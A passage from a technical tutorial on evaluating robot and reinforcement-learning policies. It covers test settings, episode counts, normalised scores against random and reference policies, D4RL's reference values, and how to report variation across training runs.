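The program usually also rescales observations before they reach the network, using averages and spreads from the training data. Suppose a joint's speed averaged 2 in training, with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 4 then enters the network as 2, an unusually high speed. If the program keeps recalculating the average during the test and it drifts to 4, the same reading enters as 0, an ordinary speed. Changing the statistics distorts scaled actions in the same way. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Success Rates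 Are Not Model Properties* that changing a robot policy's scaling statistics can lower its success rate even if the weights stay the same. The safe practice is to store the statistics with the weights, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did for their robot's actions in *WorldToken*.

Test episodes should run without exploration noise, the random variation that an agent adds to its actions during training to discover new behaviour. An agent that acts at random a tenth of the time would take about 100 random actions in a 1,000-step episode of Hopper, and a single bad one might topple the robot.

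Even without added noise, many policies output probabilities, so researchers have to choose between sampling an action and taking the most likely one. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the policy gives the right action a probability of 99% at each, and any other action ruins the attempt. Always taking the most likely action succeeds every time, while sampling succeeds in only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of episodes. But sampling can also help. In Gavenski and colleagues' grid, a policy that sampled would eventually escape the endless loop between two squares if any demonstrator took a different action in either square. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, researchers often use the average action instead. This can be the worst of the three choices, as with the obstacle that demonstrators pass on either side, where the average action steers straight into it.

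Many robot policies predict a block of actions and execute some of them before observing again. Ide and colleagues varied how many actions are executed for several policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In the ten tasks below, the arm has to pick up a named object. The "new placements" are 4 to 12 cm from that object's usual positions.

| Policy | Default number of actions | Usual starts, default | Usual starts, 10 actions | New placements, default | New placements, 10 actions |
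|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 50 | 70.5% | 87.3% | 8.6% | 12.9% |
| π0.5 | 50 | 85.7% | 98.2% | 40.2% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLA | 50 | 74.8% | 94.3% | 13.3% | 36.9% |
| X-VLA | 30 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 22.3% | 22.1% |

With the default settings, X-VLA leads π0.5 by 13.3 points on the usual starts. When both execute ten actions between observations, they are practically tied. By default, π0.5 executes 50 actions between observations, or 2.5 seconds of simulator time, which probably explains much of its lower score. But observing more often doesn't always help. In a second simulator, every policy that Ide and colleagues tested did worst with the fewest actions between observations. The best number depends on the policy and the task, so researchers should choose it before the test, like any other hyperparameter.

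Mistakes in connecting a policy to the simulator can have even larger effects. *vla-eval* (2026), which presents a program for running such tests, reports that taking the arm's position from the wrong source lowered X-VLA's success rate from 97.8% to 42%. Treating target positions as changes in position, or the reverse, gave 0%. Leaving out an undocumented cropping of the camera image lowered another policy's score by about three points. A loss that small is less likely than a score of 0% to make someone look for a bug, because it looks like an ordinary difference between methods.

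Text instructions can cause similar trouble. LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, adds strings such as "view 0 0 100 0" to most of its instructions. When Ide and colleagues removed these strings, one version of SmolVLA improved from 7.3% to 59.0% on the object tasks.

### Starting states

Test episodes should not begin in demonstrated states, so the toolkit of Gavenski and colleagues excludes those states. But a new starting state can still be almost identical to a demonstrated one. In LIBERO's object tasks, the target object always starts within 4.8 mm of a position from the demonstrations, and in six of the ten tasks it starts in the same place in every test episode.

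The last columns of the table give success rates with ten actions per observation. X-VLA and π0.5 both succeed about 98% of the time from the usual starts, but at the new placements X-VLA succeeds only 22.1% of the time and π0.5 succeeds 89.5% of the time. To exclude placements that might be too hard, Ide and colleagues kept only those where another policy, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75% of the time. The new placements lie outside the benchmark's specified region for starting states, so X-VLA's result there is compatible with its high benchmark score. But it would be badly wrong to conclude from that score that X-VLA can generally pick up these objects.

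Every method should start from the same set of states, so that none gets an easier set by luck. LIBERO supplies 50 starting states for each task. *NF-VLA* (2026) ran one episode from each state on 40 tasks, for a total of 2,000 episodes.

### Time limits and returns

The time limit on an episode affects which behaviour scores well. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Hopper with a limit of 300 steps and let them observe the time remaining. The agents learned to leap forward just before the end to gain a little extra distance. This raises the score in a 300-step test but would lower it in a longer one, because the agents would fall after the leap.

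The time limit for testing doesn't have to match the one for training. Pardo and colleagues also trained Hopper agents in episodes of only 200 steps, with a learning algorithm that accounted for the reward the agent could have earned after the time limit. One of these agents then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours. If the aim is a robot that keeps walking, a long test is more informative than one as short as the training episodes.

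In tasks that end in success or failure, the step limit sets how slow a policy can be and still succeed. The experiments in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) allowed 250 steps for moving a can and 650 for hanging up a tool. Success rates from tests with different limits aren't comparable, even if the task has the same name.

The score of an episode is the undiscounted sum of its true rewards. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards, but Pardo and colleagues point out that this isn't necessary when episodes have a maximum length, because the sum is then finite. Discounting can hide large differences. Suppose two robots earn one point per step, and one falls after 300 steps while the other walks for 1,000. Their returns are 300 and 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, they become 95.1 and 100.0, which makes the robots look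 almost equally good.

Researchers also have to check that they are adding up the right reward. Training software often replaces the environment's reward with a learned one, and the test may run in the same modified environment. Users of the imitation library can still recover the true return from a separate record, according to its documentation.

### How many episodes

The average return over E episodes is an estimate of the expected return J(π). Its standard error, which describes how far such an average typically is from the true value, is

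$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{E}},\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E-1}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\left(G_i-\bar G\right)^2},$$

where G_i is the return of episode i and Ḡ is their average. Take the invented walking robot from the beginning, and assume that in the long run it earns 2,900 in three quarters of its episodes and 900 in the rest. Its expected return is 2,400 and the standard deviation is about 866.

| Episodes | Standard error of the average return | Approximate 95% margin | Standard error of the success rate |
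|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 274 | ±537 | 13.7 points |
| 50 | 122 | ±240 | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 87 | ±170 | 4.3 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many episodes. With ten episodes, the margin is rough because the returns take only two values. In about 6% of such tests, the agent would never fall, and the researchers would report an average of 2,900 with a standard error of zero.

For a success rate p measured over E episodes, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/E). The action-chunking experiments tested each trained policy for 250 episodes on robomimic tasks and 40 on LIBERO tasks. At a true success rate of 50%, the standard errors are 3.2 and 7.9 percentage points, respectively. They measure only the chance variation across one policy's episodes, not the differences between training runs.

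Shared starting states can make comparisons more precise. If the returns of methods A and B have standard deviations s_A and s_B and a correlation of ρ across starting states, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\,s_A s_B}{E}}.$$

With 50 episodes per method and a standard deviation of 866 for both, the standard error of the difference in mean return is 173 points if the paired returns are uncorrelated and 110 if their correlation ρ is 0.6. Using the same starting states for both methods helps more when the starting state has a larger effect on the outcome. If most falls come from chance events later in the episode, it hardly helps.

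### Testing the same checkpoint again

Fixing every seed doesn't guarantee the same score twice. Yang and colleagues tested 50 policies in a simulated kitchen, running each policy three times on the same full set of 1,150 episodes with the same environment and policy seeds. The median gap between a policy's highest and lowest success rates was still 1.39 percentage points. For a quarter of the policies the gap was about 2.1 points or more, and the largest was 4.09, for a policy that scored 61.0%, 57.0% and 60.0%.

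Yang and colleagues explain that neither the simulator nor the policy's method of generating actions is bit-for-bit reproducible. Presumably, a tiny rounding difference can change how the gripper touches an object, which then changes the rest of the episode.

Using identical seeds removed surprisingly little of the variation. If every episode were an independent draw with the success rates by task that Yang and colleagues report for their 219-million-parameter policies, three tests of one policy would typically differ by about 1.6 to 1.9 points. That is only slightly more than the 1.39 points they found with everything fixed. A one-point lead on a single run of this test is therefore very weak evidence that one policy is better than another.

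Physical robots can be even less repeatable. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) ran each policy three times on every scene. In one set of five scenes, an ACT policy had to put bread on a plate. In every scene, it succeeded in at least one of its three runs and failed in at least one other.

Averaging several runs of the whole test, as Yang and colleagues did, reduces this error. If the number of episodes is fixed, using new starting states is usually better than repeating old ones, because new starts average out both the differences between starts and chance events within episodes.

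### The test in pseudocode

The procedure below tests one policy R times from each of E starting states. T is the time limit, and k is the number of actions the policy executes before it observes again. The procedure computes the standard error from the average for each starting state, because repeats from the same start are not independent samples of the task.

```text
load the chosen checkpoint             # latest or averaged weights
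load the scaling statistics stored with it
switch off learning, exploration noise and teacher feedback
fix the action rule                    # sampled, most likely or average
fix k, T and the list of E starts      # same starts for every method,

# none close to a demonstrated one

for i = 1 to E:
    for j = 1 to R:
        reset the environment to start i
        clear the policy's memory
        G = 0;  t = 0;  over = false

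        while not over:
            observe the environment and scale the observation
            plan = the policy's next actions
            for each of the first k actions in plan:
                take the action
                G = G + true reward    # no discounting
                t = t + 1
                if the task has ended or t = T:
                    over = true
                    leave the inner loop

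        result[i, j] = G
    g[i] = average of result[i, 1], ..., result[i, R]

score = average of g[1], ..., g[E]
SE    = standard deviation of g[1], ..., g[E], divided by sqrt(E)

report score, SE, E, R, T, k and the other settings
```

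## Expressing the score relative to a reference policy

A test measures an agent's average true return in the task's own points, which are worth more in some tasks than in others. In HalfCheetah, a well-trained agent earns about 12,000 points more than one that acts at random. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, reaching the goal earns one point and failing earns none. If researchers averaged raw returns over both tasks, closing 1% of the gap between the random and well-trained HalfCheetah agents would raise the average about 120 times as much as going from never solving the maze to always solving it.

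Raw averages can mislead even when the tasks are similar. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) reports results for offline algorithms on the benchmark of the same name. With the medium-replay data, BRAC-v scored 5,641 on HalfCheetah and −1 on Hopper, while BCQ scored 4,464 and 1,058. BRAC-v has the higher raw average (2,820 to 2,761), although its Hopper agent was hardly better than random. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a well-trained one scores 100, BRAC-v averages about 24 and BCQ about 36.

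### Two formulas

The usual normalised score measures how far an agent has moved from random behaviour towards a reference policy:

$$S=\frac{J_{\text{agent}}-J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{ref}}-J_{\text{random}}}.$$

Some benchmarks multiply it by 100. For the walking robots in B-Pref, Lee and colleagues used a simpler ratio, with reinforcement learning (RL) on the true reward as the reference:

$$S_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{J_{\text{agent}}}{J_{\text{RL on true reward}}}.$$

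Suppose a random policy earns 200, the reference 1,000 and the agent 600. The first formula gives (600 − 200)/(1,000 − 200) = 0.50, and the ratio gives 600/1,000 = 0.60. The ratio is higher because it counts the 200 points that the agent could have earned by acting at random. A random policy would score 0.20 under the ratio.

The ratio fails when returns are negative. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the reference reaches the goal in 100 steps and the agent takes 200. Their returns are −100 and −200, so the ratio is 2.0. The slower agent looks twice as good as the reference. If a random policy takes 500 steps, the first formula gives (−200 + 500)/(−100 + 500) = 0.75, which correctly ranks the agent below the reference.

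The ratio depends on where the task's designers happened to put zero. Adding 1,000 points to every return in this example changes nobody's behaviour, but it turns the ratio of 2.0 into 800/900 ≈ 0.89. In the first formula, an added constant b and a positive factor a both cancel:

$$\frac{(aJ_{\text{agent}}+b)-(aJ_{\text{random}}+b)}{(aJ_{\text{ref}}+b)-(aJ_{\text{random}}+b)}=S.$$

A constant added to the reward at every step cancels only if all episodes have the same length.

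B-Pref's walking tasks have no negative rewards, so the sign problem doesn't arise there. For its robot-arm tasks, Lee and colleagues report success rates, which already run from 0 to 1.

### What papers mean by "optimal"

Papers use the words "optimal" and "expert" for several kinds of reference, and the same agent can score very differently against each.

In tasks with few states, researchers can calculate the highest possible expected return. Freire and colleagues did this for the discrete tasks in their diagnostic suite with value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. When the highest expected return is scored as 1, no policy can have an expected score above 1.

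In larger tasks, the reference is often an agent trained on the true reward, as in B-Pref. Such an agent is rarely optimal, and training it for longer would lower the other agents' normalised scores. In the comparison by Metcalf and colleagues, three preference-trained methods scored 1.10 on the four-legged robot, which was possible only because the reference agent was not optimal.

Imitation papers usually use the demonstrator as the reference policy. Gavenski and colleagues give an example where a random policy earns 0, the demonstrator earns 75, and the optimal return is 100. An agent that earns 75 scores 1 relative to the demonstrator, although it is 25 points short of optimal. If the demonstrator had earned 100, the same agent would score 0.75.

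If the demonstrator is a person, or a program that is no longer available, researchers may have to use the average return in the recorded demonstrations. This average can differ from the demonstrator's expected return, especially if there are few recordings or someone has removed the failed attempts. In *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues, 2026), the demonstrator for the four-legged Ant had returns with a mean of 5,765 and a standard deviation of 621. An average over four of its episodes would have a standard error of 311, or about 5% of the difference between the random policy's mean return and the demonstrator's. The researchers avoided this problem by running the demonstrator's network, which came with their dataset, on the same 10,000 test seeds as the agents.

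Their HalfCheetah result shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Their agent earned 9,960 and its demonstrator 9,512, for a normalised score of 1.05. D4RL's reference policy earned 12,135, and on that scale the agent would score about 0.82. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different versions of the environment, but it shows that an agent can beat its demonstrator without coming close to the best possible score.

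Gavenski and colleagues would reserve the word "expert" for demonstrators verified to be optimal, and call the rest "teachers". They list four conditions for verification: finitely many states, finitely many actions, full observation of the state, and demonstrations that cover every state. These conditions seem too strict for choosing a reference score. CartPole has infinitely many states, yet its highest possible return is known to be the number of steps allowed, as they point out. Nobody knows the highest possible return for driving, so a careful author would name the reference policy there and avoid the word "optimal".

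### Regret

Regret is the gap between the expected return of the best possible policy, π*, and that of the agent:

$$\text{regret}(\pi)=J(\pi^*)-J(\pi).$$

An optimal policy has zero regret. In the survey's example, an agent that copies the demonstrator perfectly has a regret of 25, although its shortfall from the demonstrator is zero.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, call this measure the expected value difference. They find the policy that is best under the learned reward, then subtract its true return from that of the policy that is best under the true reward. The result shows whether the learned reward leads to good behaviour, even if its values look nothing like those of the true reward. Theoretical papers also use the name "sub-optimality gap". *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*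 (2026), for example, proves an upper limit on this gap for an offline algorithm, using discounted returns.

Regret doesn't need a random baseline, but it is in the task's own points, so researchers can't average it across tasks any more than they can raw returns. Dividing it by the range from random to optimal solves this and leads back to the normalised score. When the reference is optimal,

$$1-S=\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)}{J(\pi^*)-J_{\text{random}}}.$$

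In studies of agents that learn as they go, "regret" usually means the sum of these gaps over all learning episodes. This sum includes the agent's early mistakes, which a test of the finished policy leaves out.

### How the reference can change a ranking

On a single task, normalising can't change the order of two agents if both are scored against the same references and the reference policy beats random. Normalising can change their overall order across several tasks, because the references determine how much each task counts.

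Suppose a random policy earns 0 on each of two tasks and the reference policy earns 100 on the first. On the second, the reference might be a mediocre policy that earns 10 or a better one that earns 20.

| Agent | Return on task 1 | Return on task 2 | Average score, second reference 10 | Average score, second reference 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.575 |
| B | 60 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.525 |

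B leads with the weaker reference and A with the stronger one, although neither agent has changed. The difference between their averages over K tasks is

$$\bar S_A-\bar S_B=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{J_{A,k}-J_{B,k}}{J_{\text{ref},k}-J_{\text{random},k}}.$$

Each task's weight is one divided by its range. Agent A leads by 30 points on the first task, which has a range of 100, and agent B leads by 4 points on the second. The two agents tie if the second task's range is about 13.3, because 4/13.3 is about 30/100.

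The same reversal can happen with real results. Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues tested GAIfO and BCO, two methods that learn from a demonstrator's states without seeing its actions. GAIfO earned 2,586 on Hopper and 1,989 on HalfCheetah, and BCO earned 1,157 and 6,776. With the study's reference scores, BCO has the better average over these two tasks, 0.522 to 0.482. With D4RL's reference scores, GAIfO leads by 0.492 to 0.465, because D4RL's range is wider on HalfCheetah, where BCO earned more, and narrower on Hopper. The study and D4RL use different versions of the environments, so this comparison illustrates the effect but doesn't correct the study's results. Over all five tasks in the study, GAIfO leads by 0.66 to 0.59 with the study's reference scores.

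A more basic mistake is to score competing methods against different references on the same task. The imitation library's *Benchmark Summary* lists raw and normalised scores for four algorithms, averaged over ten runs each. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, AIRL has a higher raw score than DAgger (286.7 against 283.8) but a lower normalised score (0.970 against 0.988). If both had been normalised with the same pair of references, AIRL would have the higher normalised score too, unless the demonstrator did worse than random.

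On each task, the numbers for AIRL, GAIL and behaviour cloning fit one shared pair of reference scores, apart from rounding. DAgger's numbers don't fit that pair on any of the five tasks, most likely because its runs used separately measured reference scores. With the same references as the others, DAgger would score about 0.96 on Swimmer, and its average over the five tasks would fall from 0.995 to about 0.965. It would still have the highest average, but its lead over GAIL would shrink by about half.

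### Scores outside the range, and errors in the scale

A score above 1 means that the agent earned more than the reference, and a score below 0 means that it earned less than a random policy. D4RL's traffic tasks include extreme examples of both. In one, where cars merge onto a road, the algorithm AlgaeDICE scored 196.4 on the 0–100 scale. It earned 534 points, while the reference, a hand-designed controller, earned about 330, judging by the published pairs of raw and normalised scores. In another, set on a ring road, BRAC-v scored −91.2 because it earned −338 points, compared with roughly −165 for random actions. A policy can do worse than random if it makes the same bad choice every time, like the versions of GAIL that prolonged episodes when every step lost them a point.

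A score above 1 is desirable if the goal is to get the task done, but is a concern if the goal is to copy the demonstrator faithfully. Gavenski and colleagues point out that an agent with such a score may not have learned the demonstrator's exact behaviour.

A score between 0 and 1 doesn't measure the fraction of the task that an agent has learned. For example, a Hopper that earns 1,000 points by standing still would score about 0.31 (31 on D4RL's scale) without hopping.

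Some researchers truncate scores, so that anything above 1 counts as 1 and anything below 0 counts as 0. This stops one very high score from dominating an average, but it discards information. An agent that scores 1.4 on one task and 0.6 on another averages 1.0 without truncation and 0.8 with it. Truncating each episode's score is worse than truncating the average for a task, because a demonstrator whose episodes score 1.2 half the time and 0.8 otherwise would average 0.9 instead of the 1.0 it has by definition.

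When the reference is hardly better than a random policy, small differences in return become large differences in score. If a random policy earns 190 and the reference 200, each point of return adds 0.1 to the score, and an agent's standard error of 5 points becomes 0.5 on the normalised scale. One such task can dominate an average over many tasks. If the reference does worse than random, better agents get lower scores. In either case, it is better to find a stronger reference or report that task only in raw points.

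The reference scores are themselves averages over a limited number of episodes. If e_agent, e_ref and e_random are the standard errors of the three average returns, and these come from separate episodes, the standard error of the normalised score is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(S)\approx\frac{\sqrt{e_{\text{agent}}^2+S^2e_{\text{ref}}^2+(1-S)^2e_{\text{random}}^2}}{J_{\text{ref}}-J_{\text{random}}}.$$

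In the first example, the range is 800 points. If each average has a standard error of 40, the agent's score of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.061, compared with 0.050 if the references were exact. For an agent that scores 1.0, the standard error is 0.071, because an error in the reference then changes the score as much as an equal error in the agent's return. Running more test episodes for the agent doesn't reduce the reference's part of the error.

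This matters most for claims that an agent has beaten its demonstrator. In Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues's HalfCheetah experiment, the demonstrator's returns had a standard deviation of 539. The average of ten episodes would have had a standard error of 170 points, or 0.017 on the normalised scale. With 10,000 episodes the standard error is about 5 points, so chance in the demonstrator's episodes can't explain the agent's lead of 447. These standard errors don't show how much the agent's own return would vary if someone trained it again, which would take repeated training runs to measure.

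### D4RL's fixed reference scores

D4RL removes the choice of reference by publishing fixed scores for each environment. Fu, Nachum and colleagues measured the random scores over 100 episodes of uniformly random actions. The "expert" that scores 100 differs from one group of tasks to another. These are the values that *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists:

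| Task | Random (score 0) | Reference (score 100) | Source of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −280.18 | 12,135.0 | Agent trained by reinforcement learning |
| Hopper | −20.27 | 3,234.3 | Same |
| Walker-2D | 1.63 | 4,592.3 | Same |
| Robot hand: twirl a pen | 96.26 | 3,076.83 | Policy cloned from people, then improved by reinforcement learning |
| Robot hand: open a door | −56.51 | 2,880.57 | Same |
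| Robot hand: hammer a nail | −274.86 | 12,794.13 | Same |
| Robot hand: move a ball | −6.43 | 4,233.88 | Same |
| AntMaze | 0.0 | 1.0 | Estimated maximum |

In AntMaze, the normalised score is the percentage of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal, so a score of 80 means the robot fails a fifth of the time. On HalfCheetah, 80 means the agent's average return is four fifths of the way from a random policy's to that of one particular trained agent. An average over all of D4RL's tasks mixes these meanings.

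Fixed references let researchers compare new results with old ones without rerunning everything. The 2026 study that lists these values took many of its scores for competing methods from earlier papers. But the shared scale didn't make every published score comparable. CQL's published scores came from an older version of the walking datasets, so the researchers used a later paper's results. They reran EPQ because its published scores came from a different amount of training.

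On D4RL's fixed scale, a score of 100 no longer means "as good as the demonstrator", which is a drawback for imitation research. D4RL uses the same reference scores for every dataset from an environment, including those recorded by a half-trained policy. A policy cloned from the medium-quality HalfCheetah data scored 36.1, but it may be a fairly good copy of a mediocre demonstrator. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) uses D4RL's scale for imitation learning and describes 100 as expert-level performance. That is accurate for D4RL's reference expert, but readers also need the demonstrations' return to see how much the agent learned from them.

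Fixed reference scores can also become outdated when the simulator changes. The robomimic developers reran several D4RL baselines and matched an earlier paper's results except for a few on HalfCheetah. They suspect their newer version of the simulator caused the difference. If the same behaviour earns a different return in a new version, its normalised score changes too, and a reader may mistake this for a difference between algorithms.

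D4RL keeps its reference scores in a single code file. Its successor, Minari, can store them with each dataset, along with the number of episodes used to compute them, which is 100 by default according to Farama's *Source code for minari.utils*. The creator of a dataset can supply the upper reference as a number or have Minari measure it by running an expert policy. Storing the references with the dataset makes it easier to trace a scale to its source, but two datasets for the same environment can have different references, so researchers should check that these match before comparing normalised scores.

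### What to publish with a normalised score

Researchers should publish the raw average returns of the agent, the random policy and the reference for every task, so that readers can switch to another reference or recalculate a score that looks wrong. They should also identify the reference policy and the reward it was trained on, if any, because a number labelled only "expert" could come from any of the policies in the D4RL table. They should report the number of episodes behind each average, the spread of those episodes' returns, the formula, the version of the environment, any truncation, and whether the reference faced the same starting states as the agents.

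Readers can use raw returns to catch simple mistakes in normalised scores. In the results of Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues, the method MAHALO earned 87.4 on Swimmer, where the random policy earned 0.73 and the demonstrator 355.4. The printed normalised score is 0.0248, but these returns give (87.4 − 0.73)/(355.4 − 0.73) ≈ 0.244. The error also lowered MAHALO's average for the five tasks, which should be about 0.349 instead of 0.305. Correcting it doesn't change the ranking, in which MAHALO is last.

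## Repeating the training and reporting the spread

A normalised score describes one trained policy, but most papers make claims about the method that produced it. Training again with the same method produces a different policy, which may do much better or worse. Each training run therefore counts as only one observation of the method, however many episodes are used to test the agent. For this reason, researchers train several agents with each method, test each one, and report the average and spread of their scores.

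### Why training runs differ

Two training runs start from different random weights and learn from the same examples in a different order. Agents that practise in the environment also explore at random, and an early lucky discovery can change what they experience afterwards. In imitation learning, researchers may draw a new set of demonstrations for each run. In preference learning, the queries come from the agent's own behaviour, so a small early difference leads to different queries, different answers and a different learned reward.

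Even the order of the data may matter. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, trained language models to carry out tasks on a computer by imitating another model's recorded attempts. They tried mixtures of the best 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 sources of tasks, with each mixture either shuffled or presented with the sources in rotation. With eight sources, the average success rate on three benchmarks was 17.5% when the data was shuffled and 19.3% when the sources were rotated. Four sources worked best with shuffling, and eight with rotation. Each figure seems to come from a single trained model, so it's hard to separate the effect of order from chance.

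Fixing the random seed does not remove the problem. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that some calculations on graphics processors vary even with the same seed. A fixed seed may also happen to suit one algorithm better than another, and a result from one seed doesn't show whether the method works with others.

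Researchers have to decide which of these sources of variation to include. If every run uses the same demonstrations, the spread measures how much results vary when retraining on that set. It leaves out the variation that comes from collecting new demonstrations, which most people who might use the method would have to do.

### More runs or more episodes

Suppose researchers train S agents and test each for E episodes. If the agents' expected scores have a standard deviation of σ_run, and one agent's episodes have a standard deviation of σ_ep, the variance of the overall average is

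$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{S\,E}.$$

Running more episodes reduces only the second term. The table gives the standard error, which is the square root of this variance, for σ_run = 0.20 and σ_ep = 0.30 on a normalised scale.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.202 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.117 |
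| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.116 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.064 |

Testing ten training runs on 10 episodes each gives a much better estimate of a method's performance than testing three runs on 100 episodes each, and it uses a third as many episodes. If researchers tested one run on 100 episodes and considered only the variation between episodes, they would calculate a standard error of 0.03, but the true standard error for the method is nearly seven times as large.

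Training usually costs far more than testing, so the best balance depends on the prices. If one training run costs as much as c test episodes, the most precise estimate for a fixed budget comes from

$$E^*=\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}\sqrt{c}$$

episodes per run. With the spreads above and c = 10,000, that is 150 episodes. Beyond that number, the money is better spent on another training run.

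To get a standard error, researchers can average each agent's episodes into one score, calculate the standard deviation of the S scores, and divide it by √S. They don't have to estimate the two spreads separately, because the episode noise is already in those scores.

A common mistake is to test one trained agent several times and treat the tests as repeated training runs. *Reliably compare algorithm performance*, a tutorial for the imitation library, shows how to compare two CartPole policies with a permutation test. The test repeatedly shuffles the episode scores between the policies and counts how often this produces a difference at least as large as the real one. According to the tutorial, a significant result applies only to "these specific trained models". To compare the algorithms, users would have to run the same test on the average returns from several independent training runs of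 each.

Raoof and colleagues report standard errors from three tests of each model, so these errors don't include variation from retraining. For one reinforcement learning method, they also compared three training runs that differed only in minor settings. The average success rates were 21.7%, 21.2% and 19.7%, so they conclude that the procedure is reproducible to within about two points. But the runs differed more on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%, with reported standard errors of only 1.2 to 1.5 points.

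A two-point spread is small compared with the gain of about five points that Raoof and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning, but large compared with many of the differences between their training sets. For example, the best two mixtures in the shuffled order averaged 18.2% and 18.1%.

### Three ways to report the spread

Papers often report a score such as "0.46 ± 0.26" without explaining the second number, which can be any of three quantities. The imitation library's benchmark table shows how much they differ. The library's developers trained AIRL ten times on Walker-2D, and the normalised scores averaged 0.461 with a standard deviation of 0.264.

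The standard deviation measures how much individual runs differ. It's the most useful figure for someone who plans to train a single agent, and it doesn't shrink systematically as researchers add runs.

The standard error measures the uncertainty of the average, which here is taken over training runs instead of episodes. For AIRL, the standard deviation over 10 runs is 0.264, so the standard error is 0.264/√10 ≈ 0.083. A reader who mistakes the standard error for the standard deviation will think the results vary about a third as much between runs as they do.

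A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true mean. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain it. For a small number of runs, the usual formula is

$$\bar x\pm t_{S-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt S},$$

where x̄ is the average score, s is the standard deviation, and t depends on the number of runs. It is 2.26 for ten runs, so AIRL's interval is 0.461 ± 0.19, or roughly 0.27 to 0.65. With three runs and the same standard deviation, t would be 4.30 and the interval 0.461 ± 0.66. That range extends from worse than random to better than the demonstrator.

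The multiplier is so large because three runs are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the one calculated from three runs.

### How few runs became normal

By 2018, researchers had evidence that published results in deep reinforcement learning were fragile. Castro cites a paper from that year by Henderson and colleagues, which showed how sensitive algorithms are to network architecture, reward scaling and implementation details. Running each method more times would have helped, but benchmarks increasingly needed more computing. Agarwal and colleagues found that five or fewer runs had been common since researchers started training deep networks on Atari games. Five runs on each of more than 50 games could take one graphics processor over 1,000 days.

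The number of runs still varies widely. Kripner and Straka use one per model, Luu and colleagues use five, and Metcalf and colleagues use ten.

Agarwal and colleagues studied what a few training runs can establish, using Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of practice per game. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs and compared algorithms by their median score across the games. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on every game and tested each agent for 100 episodes. They then drew small sets of runs from the full set to see what a typical study might have reported.

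The medians varied so much that some published rankings were probably wrong. For example, the algorithm OTR had a higher published score than DER, but DER may be better. In another test, Agarwal and colleagues compared an algorithm with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised artificially. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement with medians took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Even when they left the scores unchanged, two sets of 100 runs could differ by up to 20%.

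The median score across games is also biased when each game's average comes from only a few runs, because errors in those averages change which game lands in the middle. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, more than a third of SPR's lead over a competitor.

### Summaries for many runs and tasks

Agarwal and colleagues recommend several summaries that work better with few runs. Below, x_{m,n} is the normalised score of run n on task m, with M tasks and S runs per task.

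The interquartile mean (IQM) pools all M × S scores, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A single extreme score can't dominate it, and it uses more of the data than the median does. In the test with artificially raised scores, it detected improvements with far fewer runs than the median.

The optimality gap measures how far the scores fall short of a target γ, usually 1:

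$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{MS}\sum_{m,n}\max(\gamma-x_{m,n},\,0).$$

Scores above the target earn no extra credit, so a brilliant run can't make up for a failed one.

A performance profile is a curve that shows, for every score τ, the share of runs that did better than τ:

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{MS}\sum_{m,n}\mathbf 1[x_{m,n}>\tau].$$

If one method's curve is above another's everywhere, the first method is better by any reasonable summary. But the curves often cross, and then the ranking depends on what the reader cares about.

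The probability of improvement estimates how likely a run of one method is to beat a run of another, by any margin, on a randomly chosen task. Researchers compare every run of the first method with every run of the second on each task, count each tie as half a win, and average the results over tasks.

These summaries can disagree even in a tiny invented example with four runs on each of two tasks:

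| Method | Scores on task 1 | Scores on task 2 | Mean | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.313 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.275 |

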